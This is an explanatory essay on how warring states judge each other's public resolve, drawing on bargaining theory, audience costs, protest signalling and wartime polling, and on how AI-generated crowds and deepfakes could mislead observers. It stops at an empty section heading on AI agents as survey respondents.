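# Synthetic media and how warring states judge each other's public resolve

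## What public resolve is and why states at war must guess at it

Public resolve is the willingness of a state's population, as distinct from its leaders or its army, to bear the hardship and losses of a war. Governments at war try to estimate the enemy's public resolve because leaders face less pressure to make concessions when their population will endure a great deal. Nobody can observe resolve directly, so governments rely partly on visible signs such as crowds, protests, opinion polls and posts on social media. Generative AI, software that produces images, video, sound or text on request, has made such signs easy to fake. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, Facebook users shared a video of young Iranians chanting "we love Israel". The fact-checker Williams (2025) found in *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated* that the video was synthetic.

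Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many such fakes, and experiments have tested some of their effects on people's beliefs. There is much less evidence on whether a fake has ever changed a wartime government's decisions. Most arguments about this are inferences from theory, so the theory needs careful explanation.

### Resolve and who holds it

Resolve is a side's willingness to keep fighting or stand firm despite the costs. Political scientists disagree on the details, and Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro list several rival meanings in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Some scholars define resolve as the largest risk of a breakdown in bargaining that a party will accept, which depends on the military balance, the stakes and the costs of war. Others treat it as closer to a character trait, a readiness to take risks or to endure costs. Endurance is prominent in studies of how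 democracies react to casualties, and it is the meaning that best suits a population. Civilians lose relatives, income and electricity, and either go along with the war or stop doing so, but they do not decide how far to push a threat in a crisis.

In *Resolve in international politics*, the Harvard political scientist Kertzer (2019) argues that resolve comes from the interaction between a person's situation and dispositions. The situation includes the costs of fighting and of backing down, such as damage to reputation, according to NSI's summary of the same talk, *Resolve in International Politics* (2019). Kertzer tested the idea on Americans' attitudes to military interventions, using a laboratory experiment and a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample. The experiments varied the situation and measured participants' dispositions. Dispositions were especially important,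 and they were the same ones that researchers use to explain differences in willpower generally. In *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017), Kertzer found that two of them, people's attitudes to time and to risk, help explain why certain costs of war matter more to some people than to others.

This makes an enemy's resolve hard to judge from outside. An intelligence service can count the bombs and the blackouts, but two populations under the same bombardment may differ a good deal in how long they hold out. The experiments asked Americans about interventions abroad, so they are only indirect evidence about people under attack. Judgments of resolve can also be circular, as when an observer calls a side resolved because it kept fighting and then explains its persistence by its resolve. Kertzer avoided this by measuring resolve independently of the outcome it was supposed to explain. Researchers can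 do that in a survey, but a government in the middle of a war mostly cannot.

Leaders, soldiers and civilians can also differ in resolve. In a study for the US Army, researchers at RAND (2018), an American policy research organisation, located national will to fight in government decision-makers, because governments decide whether to continue or end a war. Their model treats popular support as one of 15 variables that affect those decisions. A companion RAND study, *Will to Fight*, deals with soldiers and their units, and its researchers found no generally accepted definition of the term. In 2015 the US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, complained that Iraqi troops who vastly outnumbered Islamic State fighters had shown no will to fight. A poll of Iraqi civilians would not have revealed whether those units would hold.

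### When a government needs its public

A population can withhold support that a war needs. Voters can remove the leaders running it. Young men can avoid enlistment, taxpayers can evade taxes, and strikes or riots can tie down troops the government wants at the front. How much this matters depends on how far the government can replace consent with force.

According to RAND's researchers, a "supportive or at least submissive population" reduces the political risk to leaders, so submission is enough. They expect strongly totalitarian governments to keep support through coercion and strongly democratic ones to keep it through legitimacy, while governments in between have the most difficulty. They make an exception for democracies that fight long wars over less than vital interests, where support may erode. These are hypotheses drawn from a literature review, interviews and 15 historical cases,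 and the researchers say they have not tested them.

If they are roughly right, even a genuine protest means different things in different places. In a democracy with an election six months away, a large anti-war march gives an enemy some reason to wait for better terms. In a police state, the same march may lead only to arrests, unless it grows too large to suppress or the soldiers sent to suppress it refuse. An observer therefore has to estimate both what the population feels and how much that feeling influences the people who decide.

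### Why costly wars happen anyway

The standard account of why such estimates matter is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so for almost any war there should be a settlement that would have left both better off. Fearon asks why rational leaders don't find it.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war imposes losses of cA on A and cB on B. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than p − cA. B will accept any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have anything less than p + cB. The settlements between those limits form the bargaining range, the set that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever war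 imposes losses. Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize.

Now let p be 0.5 and let A's cost of war be 0.10. B's cost depends on its public.

| B's public | B's cost of war | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Irresolute | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

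A settlement exists in both rows, but how much A can get differs between them, and A's leaders very much want to know which row describes their situation.

Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what each side stands to gain or lose, so a population that believes its national survival is at stake can have a low cost of war even while its cities burn. This is one way to understand an American error in Vietnam that RAND's researchers describe. US officials tracked casualties and capabilities but had little idea how North Vietnam's leaders and people weighed the damage against what was at stake. In 1967 General William Westmoreland announced a "crossover point" beyond which North Vietnam could no longer sustain its losses. The following year, North Vietnam launched the Tet Offensive, its largest of the war.

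Public resolve also affects p in the model. Fearon includes "the population's willingness to prosecute a long war" among the militarily relevant facts that a state's own leaders may know better than the enemy does. A population that tires early makes defeat more likely, and this effect is separate from how much the war hurts. The numerical case holds p fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

Fearon then lets A act without knowing B's cost. A takes a share of the prize, and B either acquiesces or goes to war. A's leaders assign probability q to B's public being irresolute. If A takes 0.55, B acquiesces whether or not its public is resolved, so A gets 0.55 for certain. If A takes 0.80, an irresolute B acquiesces and a resolved B fights, so A can expect 0.80q + 0.40(1 − q). Taking 0.80 is better for A whenever q is above 0.375. A has no reason to take an amount in between, because a resolved B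 would fight over it and an irresolute B would have conceded more.

So A can rationally choose to risk war. At q = 0.40, A's best move is to take 0.80 even though it thinks war is more likely than not. If B's public is resolved, the war is worth 0.40 to A and 0.45 to B, and both would have been better off with any division that gave A between 0.40 and 0.55. Fearon shows more generally that as long as A's own costs are not too large, its best grab carries some chance of war.

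### Why asking does not help

B could tell A that its people will fight, but B gains from saying this whether or not it is true. If A demanded less every time B claimed to have a resolved public, B would always make the claim, and A would learn nothing from it. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it is as easy to send when false as when true. In Fearon's model, cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

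Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, a week before the war began, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not stand for Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, because open backing would have made Germany look like the aggressor and might have lost him the support of the Social Democrats at home. A government can thus have reasons to understate its position as well as to exaggerate it, and in this case the reason was its need for public support at home.

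A state can inform an enemy of its resolve through a costly signal, an action that an irresolute side would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved empty. None of these removes the danger of war, and some, above all mobilisation, inform the enemy because they make war more likely.

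This argument applies to public opinion with three reservations. First, Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he considers such cases very important in practice. In those cases, B's cost is only the part of the public's suffering that also hurts its leaders. Second, misjudged resolve is one of several explanations of war. Fearon gives equal standing to commitment problems, where a settlement exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it, and accurate information about the enemy public would not solve those. Third, *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining a particular war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. On that view, misreading the enemy public can make war more likely,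 but a historian will rarely be able to show that it caused a particular war.

Fearon wrote about bargaining before a war, but the same logic applies during one if the costs in the model are taken to be the costs of continuing to fight.

### Signals and indices

If governments discount what the enemy tells them, they will look for evidence that the enemy did not choose to send. The American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something the sender can manipulate, such as a speech or a diplomatic note, and it may take little effort or sacrifice to send. An index is behaviour that observers believe the sender cannot manipulate, because faking it would take too much effort or sacrifice, or because it is too deeply part of what the sender is. According to the profile *Robert Jervis*,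 he combined Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining with ideas from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people manage the impressions they make.

Whether evidence counts as an index depends on what observers believe about it. A queue outside a recruiting office is an index as long as the enemy's analysts think nobody arranged it. Once they suspect that officials ordered the men to stand there, it becomes another signal. A deceiver therefore has more to gain by counterfeiting an index than by issuing another statement, because observers have already learned to discount statements.

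Film of a crowd used to be fairly close to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake. Governments could bus people in, and editors could choose a flattering angle or reuse old footage, but somebody still needed a crowd to film. With generative AI, a picture of a crowd costs almost nothing to make, even though a real one is as hard to assemble as ever, and a distant observer usually has only the picture. Military deception has changed in a similar way. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) describes the dummy tanks that confused Nazi Germany before D-Day and notes that tools such as Grok, Nano Banana and Sora 2 now let anyone with an internet connection make a fake image or video. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, say that nearly any party to a conflict can now forge recordings of politicians and generals.

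### Synthetic media, deepfakes and fabricated displays

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real, identifiable person saying or doing something they did not. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by face-swapping. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 academic papers and found a definition, stated or implied, in 659. Of those, 95.3% covered the transfer of one person's identity onto another and only 5.9% covered wholly invented people, while some covered both. Everyday usage is looser. For example, a fact-check in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, called a video of an invented rally in Tehran a deepfake.

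The narrower usage is worth keeping because the two kinds of fake differ in who can deny them. A president who appears in a deepfake can deny it on television, but an invented crowd contains nobody who can come forward, and no one person can speak for what a population feels.

A fabricated display, such as an AI-generated protest, street interview or crowd of supporters, is false evidence of what a population feels. It can raise or lower estimates of that population's resolve. A state may want its own people to look tireless, or the enemy's people to look ready to give up. Some people who make these clips may only want viewers.

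### From display to decision

To affect a war, a fabricated display must first reach the people who advise or make up a government, through social media, the press, diplomats or an intelligence service. It must then change their estimate of the enemy public, and the new estimate must alter a decision, such as how much to demand, whether to bomb a city or when to offer terms.

Each step can fail. Millions of people may watch a clip that no official takes seriously, and an official who believes it may still care more about ammunition. Leaders can also be deceived through private channels and by their own side. In December 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that the Russian military leadership had dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances that never happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian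 regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*. Those videos were about territory, but an army or an embassy could pass false evidence of public feeling to leaders in the same way.

The last step, from a change in belief to a change in demand, is the easiest to overlook. In the numerical case, a fake could triple the probability A's leaders assign to B's public being irresolute, from q = 0.10 to q = 0.30, and their demand would stay at 0.55. A smaller shift, from 0.35 to 0.40, would raise the demand to 0.80.

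## How crowds, protests and public threats signal resolve

A crowd in an enemy capital is evidence of public resolve only if it would have been less likely to gather had the public lacked resolve. The same is true of a strike, a petition or a leader's public threat. An official statement that the nation will never surrender is not evidence of resolve, because a government can make it just as easily whether or not the public is resolved.

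Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal must penalize a dishonest sender but need not penalize an honest one. A government whose people will fight can therefore signal resolve by publicly promising war, even if it loses nothing by the promise, as long as a bluffing government would suffer for making the same one.

Each side gains by looking resolved, so observers have good reason to distrust footage of patriotic crowds. They have somewhat better reason to trust signs of exhaustion, which a government would prefer to hide. A forger can exploit that trust with a fake clip of anti-war chanting, because it looks like something the censors missed.

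### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon describes two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to carry out a threat. Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to work out how states could make their commitments believable.

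The US military alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an example of a sunk cost. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues at a meeting that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, and that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces lowered their state of alert. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes the record of that meeting.

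A made-up example shows how the two methods differ. State B holds a province, which its people value at 100 if they are resolved and at 20 if they are not. A war would do B 20 worth of damage, and B would win it half the time, so fighting is worth 30 to a resolved B and −10 to an irresolute one. Giving up the province is worth 0. A resolved B therefore fights if attacked, and an irresolute B gives way. State A cannot tell whether B is resolved. A has a one-in-five chance of attacking regardless, and otherwise attacks only if it expects B to give way.

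Suppose B must spend 20 to mobilise, and A takes mobilisation as proof of resolve. If an irresolute B mobilised, it would keep a province it values at 20 four times out of five. That average gain of 16 is less than the 20 it would spend, so it does not mobilise. A resolved B gains 56 on average, because four times out of five it keeps a province it values at 100 instead of fighting a war worth 30 to it. That is more than 20, so it mobilises. Since only a resolved B mobilises, A is right to take mobilisation as proof of resolve.

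Suppose instead that B's leader makes a public threat and would lose 15 at home by backing down. After the threat, an irresolute B would rather fight, at −10, than retreat, at −15. A no longer needs to know whether B is resolved, because B will fight either way. A resolved B does better than it did by mobilising, since it loses nothing by making the threat. But if A will attack regardless, an irresolute B must now fight for a province it would otherwise have given up.

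If the penalty at home is only 5, an irresolute B will retreat when attacked. It bluffs anyway, because bluffing would bring it 15 on average if A believed the threat. A can work this out, so B's threats lose much of their value.

Fearon's 1997 model produces the same pattern when leaders can create costs as large as they need. They never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff and called this a puzzle. One explanation, from Sawada and colleagues, is that many states cannot create large enough audience costs. In their model, small audience costs lead irresolute defenders to bluff. Challengers know this, so they sometimes test a threat, and sometimes the defender is resolved and fights. Weak audience costs can therefore make war more likely than sunk costs would.

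Sawada and colleagues also show that an action requiring little sacrifice can be informative if a state commits to a rule linking its resolve to visible actions before it knows how resolved it will be. Observers then rely on the rule, and the size of the sacrifice hardly matters. Opinion polls may work similarly. A poll costs little, but it provides some evidence of resolve if the pollster has promised to publish the results whatever they are and observers trust that promise.

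### Audience costs

Public threats make it harder for a leader to back down because they create audience costs, the domestic punishment for making a threat and then retreating. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who doesn't back down as these costs grow gives the enemy reason to think that this side would rather fight than concede.

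Both leaders may become unable to back down before either has learned enough about the other. War can then break out over something neither would have fought for at the start.

Fearon expected accountable governments, especially democracies, to create audience costs more easily and therefore win more of these contests. According to *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs* (Krosin and Shaver, 2024), this requires that citizens be able to punish the leader and that the enemy be able to see that they can. Elections meet both conditions because their dates and results are public. In a dictatorship, the people who could remove the leader may be a handful of generals, and a foreign government may have little idea what they think.

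Even in a dictatorship, citizens hold leaders to their threats to some degree. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. A government can therefore please its public with tough language and avoid most of the penalty for not acting, so a foreign observer who treats all such language as a commitment will often be wrong.

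### Why an autocrat lets a crowd gather

Street protests can let foreign governments see the risk an autocrat faces at home. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss developed this argument in *Powerful patriots* (2008), a dissertation based on a year of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews with officials, activists and others in China, Hong Kong and Japan. The Chinese government allowed anti-Japanese protests in 1985 and 2005 but suppressed them in 1990 and 1996. In 2003 it banned demonstrations against the invasion of Iraq, then relented two weeks later. It had never allowed popular demonstrations over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists cared about most.

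Weiss considers three common explanations for nationalist protest in such states. The government may be too weak to stop the crowds, it may want to distract people from problems at home, or a faction inside the regime may be using the protests against its rivals. Weiss argues that the first two do not explain why the same government detains activists the night before a march in one crisis and lets them march in another. Factional rivalry is always present, so it cannot explain the variation either.

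Weiss argues that permitting a protest is a costly signal. People who see others marching safely may join them, and may then find that they share grievances against their own government. Police can stop a small gathering fairly easily, but a movement that has spread to several cities is much harder to put down. By letting the first march go ahead, the government accepts a risk it could have avoided. As the crowds grow, concessions to the foreign state also become more dangerous, so the protest commits the government to its position as well as revealing something about its intentions.

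The bargaining advantage depends on the foreign government preferring the current ruler to the likely successor. Weiss thinks this is usually so, because a nationalist uprising would tend to bring more belligerent people to power. The assumption is less reliable in wartime, because an enemy that wants the regime to fall has no reason to make concessions to save it and may welcome the unrest.

In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. The Chinese government allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia, but prevented them in 2001, after an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Weiss found that these decisions affected American officials' beliefs about Chinese resolve. On Weiss's theory, allowing protests in 1999 showed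 that concessions would be dangerous for China's leaders, while preventing them in 2001 showed that the leaders wanted room to compromise. The study provides direct evidence on officials' beliefs, which is rare in this field. But the two provocations differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the protests.

Weiss quotes the political scientist Marc Lynch, who wrote that some Arab governments complained about a lack of demonstrators. These governments had hoped to use protests to persuade the United States to stop demanding public endorsements of its policies.

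### How protest size changes the risk

Krosin and Shaver turn Weiss's argument into a formal model. An autocrat, who cares either a great deal or only a little about a dispute, first decides how biased the national media will be. Citizens then decide whether following the news is worth the effort. Those who follow it may learn that the autocrat cares a great deal about the dispute. If they do, they protest against the foreign enemy. The enemy sees the size of the protest and either backs down or escalates. If the enemy escalates, the autocrat fights or retreats. Whatever the outcome, the crowd may then turn against the regime.

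As a protest grows, the chance that the enemy backs down rises quickly at first and then more slowly, while the chance that the protest turns on the regime rises slowly at first and then faster. In Krosin and Shaver's illustration, if a share z of citizens protests, the enemy backs down with probability √z and the protest turns on the regime with probability z². The last column of the table shows the autocrat's expected net gain from a protest of each size, using their values of a 0.8 gain if the enemy backs down and a loss of 1 if the protest turns on the regime.

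| Share of citizens protesting | Chance the enemy backs down | Chance the protest turns on the regime | Net gain to the autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 16% | 40% | 3% | 0.29 |
| 36% | 60% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 49% | 70% | 24% | 0.32 |

With these values, a crowd of more than about a third of the population adds more danger than leverage. If an uprising would be damaging enough, the autocrat does best with no protest.

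Krosin and Shaver call protest a blunt tool, because the autocrat cannot raise the pressure on the enemy without raising the danger at home. They also call it a soft one, because even the largest crowd the autocrat can bring out may not be enough to make the enemy back down. In their model, citizens can tell how biased the news is and stop following it if the bias is too strong, so an autocrat who wants a big protest has to allow a freer press.

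Azerbaijan in 1992 shows how a protest can turn against a leader. After Armenian forces captured the town of Khojaly and hundreds of civilians died in a massacre, nationalist crowds in Baku demanded a stronger military response. President Ayaz Mutallibov appeared conciliatory and claimed that opposition parties had inflated the death toll. The crowds called for him to resign, and he did so within a week, even though a counter-offensive was already in preparation.

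Krosin and Shaver assume in their model that the enemy responds to the size of the crowd, without deriving this from anything the enemy knows or wants. This limitation matters a good deal for synthetic media. The model also concerns how much the leader values the dispute, which is different from how much hardship the public will bear. People who march against a foreign power show that they are angry, but marching does not show whether they would endure a winter without heating.

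### What a generated crowd leaves out

A real crowd is informative because it might turn on the regime and the police might have to clear the square. An AI-generated crowd carries neither risk. In the table, the chance of the protest turning would fall to zero in every row, while the autocrat's gain would still rise with the size of the crowd. An autocrat who had no intention of fighting would therefore publish the same footage as one who was ready for war. The footage can raise observers' estimates of resolve only while they take it for real. An observer who knew that the crowd was generated, or that such crowds were as likely to be fake as real, should learn nothing from it.

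Faked protests are most attractive to the governments that real protests would most endanger, because those governments would gain from appearing to have allowed a real protest.

Faking a protest can still be risky for a government. Weiss argues that protests grow when people realise that protesting has become acceptable, so a convincing fake video of a march could encourage real protests at home. A cautious government would try to show the footage only to foreigners, which is hard to do on social media. Foreign officials who discover that a government has faked one protest also have reason to doubt the next one.

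Observers can also misjudge resolve when outsiders fabricate a crowd. Weiss's argument depends on the government having chosen to permit the protest, and it made no such choice if a foreign intelligence service or someone seeking online views made the clip. Fabricated footage may also hide a government's restraint. In 2001 the absence of anti-American marches was informative. If convincing footage of such marches had been circulating, American officials might have concluded that China's leaders were preparing to stand firm when they were in fact trying to keep the streets quiet.

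### Whether observers notice

Several experiments have tested whether people notice such signals and interpret them roughly as the theory expects.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,404 Americans about an imaginary crisis set in 2035. Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Its leader threatens to remove the base by force in one version and makes no threat in the other. In both, the United States says it will keep the base, and Country A does nothing. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. They randomised its region, military strength and motives so that respondents would not fill in these details for themselves.

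Respondents then judged whether the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the situation. The empty threat lowered this perceived approval by 28.6 percentage points overall, 27.1 for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship. Before respondents knew how the crisis ended, the threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Neither difference between the regime types was statistically significant.

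Takei and colleagues conclude that both democratic leaders and dictators can effectively tie their hands, which goes further than the evidence. Respondents thought a dictator's people would disapprove, but that doesn't mean they thought the disapproval would endanger the dictator. The survey also asked directly about foreign public opinion, whereas a busy official in a real crisis has to think of that question unprompted.

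In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo studied the cues people use to judge resolve. They treated the rival scholarly theories as rules of thumb that people may use when they have too much information. Their conjoint experiment varied many features of a hypothetical case at once to find out which ones affected people's judgments. They describe ordinary citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists" who reason about resolve much as specialists in deterrence do. According to Takei and colleagues, the findings from the American public largely held among decision-makers in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

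The same three researchers tested costly signals on Knesset members and the public in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Sunk costs and tied hands each affected how resolved a country seemed to both groups. This is better evidence about governments than a survey of the public alone, because the participants included people who might make such decisions. But they were reading about a hypothetical crisis, and nobody asked them whether a video was real.

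Takei and colleagues summarise a 2016 experiment by Quek in which participants with high resolve were more likely to pay sunk costs, but those payments did not change how credible receivers found their threats. This conflicts with the Knesset result on sunk costs. The two studies used different participants and methods, and it is unclear which better reflects how a government at war behaves.

### The case against audience costs

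Historians and political scientists who have looked at real crises are more sceptical. Fearon's 1994 article uses John F. Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba as one of its motivating examples. In theory, the speech should have convinced Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that Kennedy could not retreat without serious political damage at home. But Trachtenberg's 2012 study, as Takei and colleagues report it, suggests that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

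In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoid clear ultimatums because they want to keep their options open. Their publics care more about whether a policy works than whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about national honour even when nobody has made a threat. Authoritarian opponents do not seem to reason about democratic politics as the theory requires.

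Snyder and Borghard discuss the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other on the upper Nile. The British public was already furious, and cabinet hard-liners were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm before he published the government's hard-line correspondence. Observers thought that publishing it had locked Britain into its position, but public anger had produced the commitment, so the fear of punishment for inconsistency adds little to the explanation.

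Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe because they deter bluffing. Leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing make only the threats they mean to carry out, so historians rarely see anyone punished. Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection is a problem but think the reply overstates it. If leaders run no risk of punishment, their threats are not evidence of resolve, and some leaders do back down in front of their voters.

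This criticism weakens the case for threats as signals of resolve more than the case for crowds. Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public may punish a leader for a weak policy, and a large, angry and genuine crowd is direct evidence of a hawkish public, whether or not the leader has promised anything. Their criticism of observers applies to both crowds and threats. They cite research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. An official who thinks this way may attribute a protest to the regime.

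Snyder and Borghard also set a minimum standard for showing that audience costs influenced an opponent. The opponent must have looked for information about the other side's public, judged how likely that public was to punish its leader, and judged whether the leader felt vulnerable. A claim that a fabricated crowd changed a government's decision should meet a similar standard, so view counts are not enough evidence.

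### Democracies and unreliable information

False information can also weaken public threats even when no crowds are faked. Voters can punish a leader for backing down only if they know what the leader threatened and what happened afterwards. If much of what they see online is false or misleading, and supporters and opponents of the government see different accounts, fewer voters may agree that the leader retreated, which would lower the leader's expected penalty. In the numerical case, the penalty might fall from 15 to 5, and threats that A used to believe could now be bluffs.

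An experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard describe, gives this argument some support. American respondents were much more forgiving when a president who had backed down could point to new information that made retreat sensible. The experiment's scenario included that information, but a real government could invent it, and synthetic media would make it easier to fake supporting evidence.

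Autocracies that already filter the news may lose less from synthetic media than democracies do, because their threats never depended as much on a well-informed electorate. Any signalling advantage that democracies have would then shrink. That advantage may have been small to begin with, since Americans surveyed by Takei and colleagues rated a dictator's threat about as credible as a democratic leader's.

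## How leaders and citizens form a picture of the enemy public

Leaders at war rarely see the enemy population for themselves. They read summaries that officials compile from other people's reports, and they watch the news. Citizens have almost only the news and social media. Both groups can misjudge the enemy public even when nothing is faked, so a fabricated display adds to information that already contains errors.

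### What reaches a leader, and through whom

Intelligence services draw on informants, phone intercepts, prisoners and stolen documents. Officers decide which informants to believe, analysts combine the reports, and the head of the agency decides what the leader hears. An urgent intercept can reach the leader within hours, but an assessment of a population's mood usually takes weeks. Informants may invent material for money, and officers may embellish it to please their superiors. According to *IStories* (2022), Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of an investigation by the Russian outlet of that name, Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine using information from incompetent officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, whose department was known for "selling air".

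A government can also poll the enemy's population covertly, through a private firm that hides its client. This takes some weeks, and the agency that paid for the poll controls who sees the results. With open polls, fewer people handle the results before the pollster publishes them, and anyone can check the questions. Open polls may be just as useful as covert ones. A researcher writing in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, notes that many surveys before 2022 showed that Ukrainians did not want a closer relationship with Russia. In either kind of poll, interviewers can fill in the forms themselves, and respondents can be fake.

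Diplomats report their conversations with officials, business people and journalists, and their cables can reach the capital the same day. But warring states usually close their embassies and then depend on neutral countries' diplomats and occasional envoys. Other officials may hear an envoy's message before the leader does. In late August 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, went to Moscow to argue that Russia's military and economic position was deteriorating and that it should make a deal soon. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026), relying on one anonymous source close to the Kremlin, reports that Putin had cleared time for a meeting but dropped it after hearing an account of Ratcliffe's talks with a Russian security chief. An envoy is unlikely to pass on a crude fake, but could repeat an estimate that analysts at home had based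 partly on one.

Exiles and emigrants hear from relatives and former colleagues, and a well-connected exile can phone a leader directly, bypassing the intelligence agencies. Many want something from the people they talk to. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) describes former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow who had a clear motive to tell the Kremlin to invade. People who left years ago may also depend on clips from home, and may forward a false one in good faith because it matches what they hope is happening.

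Reporters and editors filter the news, which can reach a leader and millions of citizens within about an hour. In wartime, reporters often cannot enter enemy territory, so newsrooms use footage from strangers. They can publish a fake when an editor has no time to check it.

Government analysts also monitor social media with software that counts posts and sorts them by topic or mood. It produces results in minutes, and often nobody reads the individual posts. Someone with enough fake accounts can therefore change the totals without making a convincing video. Analysts may also struggle to tell whether an angry post about Iran came from Tehran or Toronto.

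A leader who doubts a clip of a protest can ask for a satellite image of the square or a report from an informant nearby. Citizens cannot do this, and most will have stopped paying attention before a fact-checker publishes anything. But leaders may also see a clip on their own phones before their analysts have looked at it. Even a leader who knows better may find it harder to offer terms if voters are convinced that the enemy's people are about to give up.

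### Why wartime polling is hard

A pollster has to reach a fair sample of the population and get honest answers from it. In a war, refugees have left, soldiers are at the front, and phone networks tend to fail in the places that are suffering most. People who do answer may be afraid of who is listening. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one does not hold, usually from fear. It is a worry in Russia, where people risk punishment for opposing the war. Sundstrom (2022), in *The improbable path to peace*, quotes Denis Volkov, head of the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, as saying that polls show not what people really think "but what they want to share".

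There are reasons besides fear to be careful with headline figures. In June 2022, 75% of Russians supported their armed forces' actions in Ukraine, 47% "definitely" and 28% "mostly", according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. An enemy estimating how many Russians would put up with a bad year should probably start from the 47%. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, reports support of 60% to 70% in phone surveys by two firms and 70% to 75% in other polls, perhaps because the firms worded the question differently. None of the official reasons for the war typically had majority support.

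A list experiment can estimate support for a war when people may be afraid to answer directly. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. Those in the first group see, for example, three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. Those in the second see the same three plus a statement that they support the war. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of the second group must support the war, although no individual has said so. The estimates are imprecise because they depend on the difference between two averages, and anyone who agrees with all four statements still reveals their support. In a list experiment on about 3,000 Russians for *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub found 61% support for the war, compared with 71% when they asked directly. Some Russians were hiding their opposition, but most of the support seems to have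 been real.

It is harder to know what such support would survive. Van Bladel (2023) found that Russia's mobilisation and defeats in the autumn of 2022 had no lasting effect on stated support for the war, although other research showed growing hesitation. Russians could have been resolved, or they could have learned to give the safe answer. Russian officials have the same problem judging their own population's support. According to *Russia Through the Kremlin's Eyes*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, the Kremlin regularly commissions surveys of Russians, and the results probably make it confident that it can sustain its losses.

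Iran is also hard to survey in wartime because its government may cut off internet access, as it did for most users during the war of June 2025. GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, surveys Iranians online and recruits some of them through software that bypasses censorship. It can't reach most of these people during a blackout. Those who still get online probably differ from other Iranians in their politics as well as their technical skills, and pollsters can't correct for these differences as easily as for age and education. Phone calls may still work, but Iranians have good reason to be guarded when a stranger calls during a war to ask about the government.

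### AI agents as survey respondents

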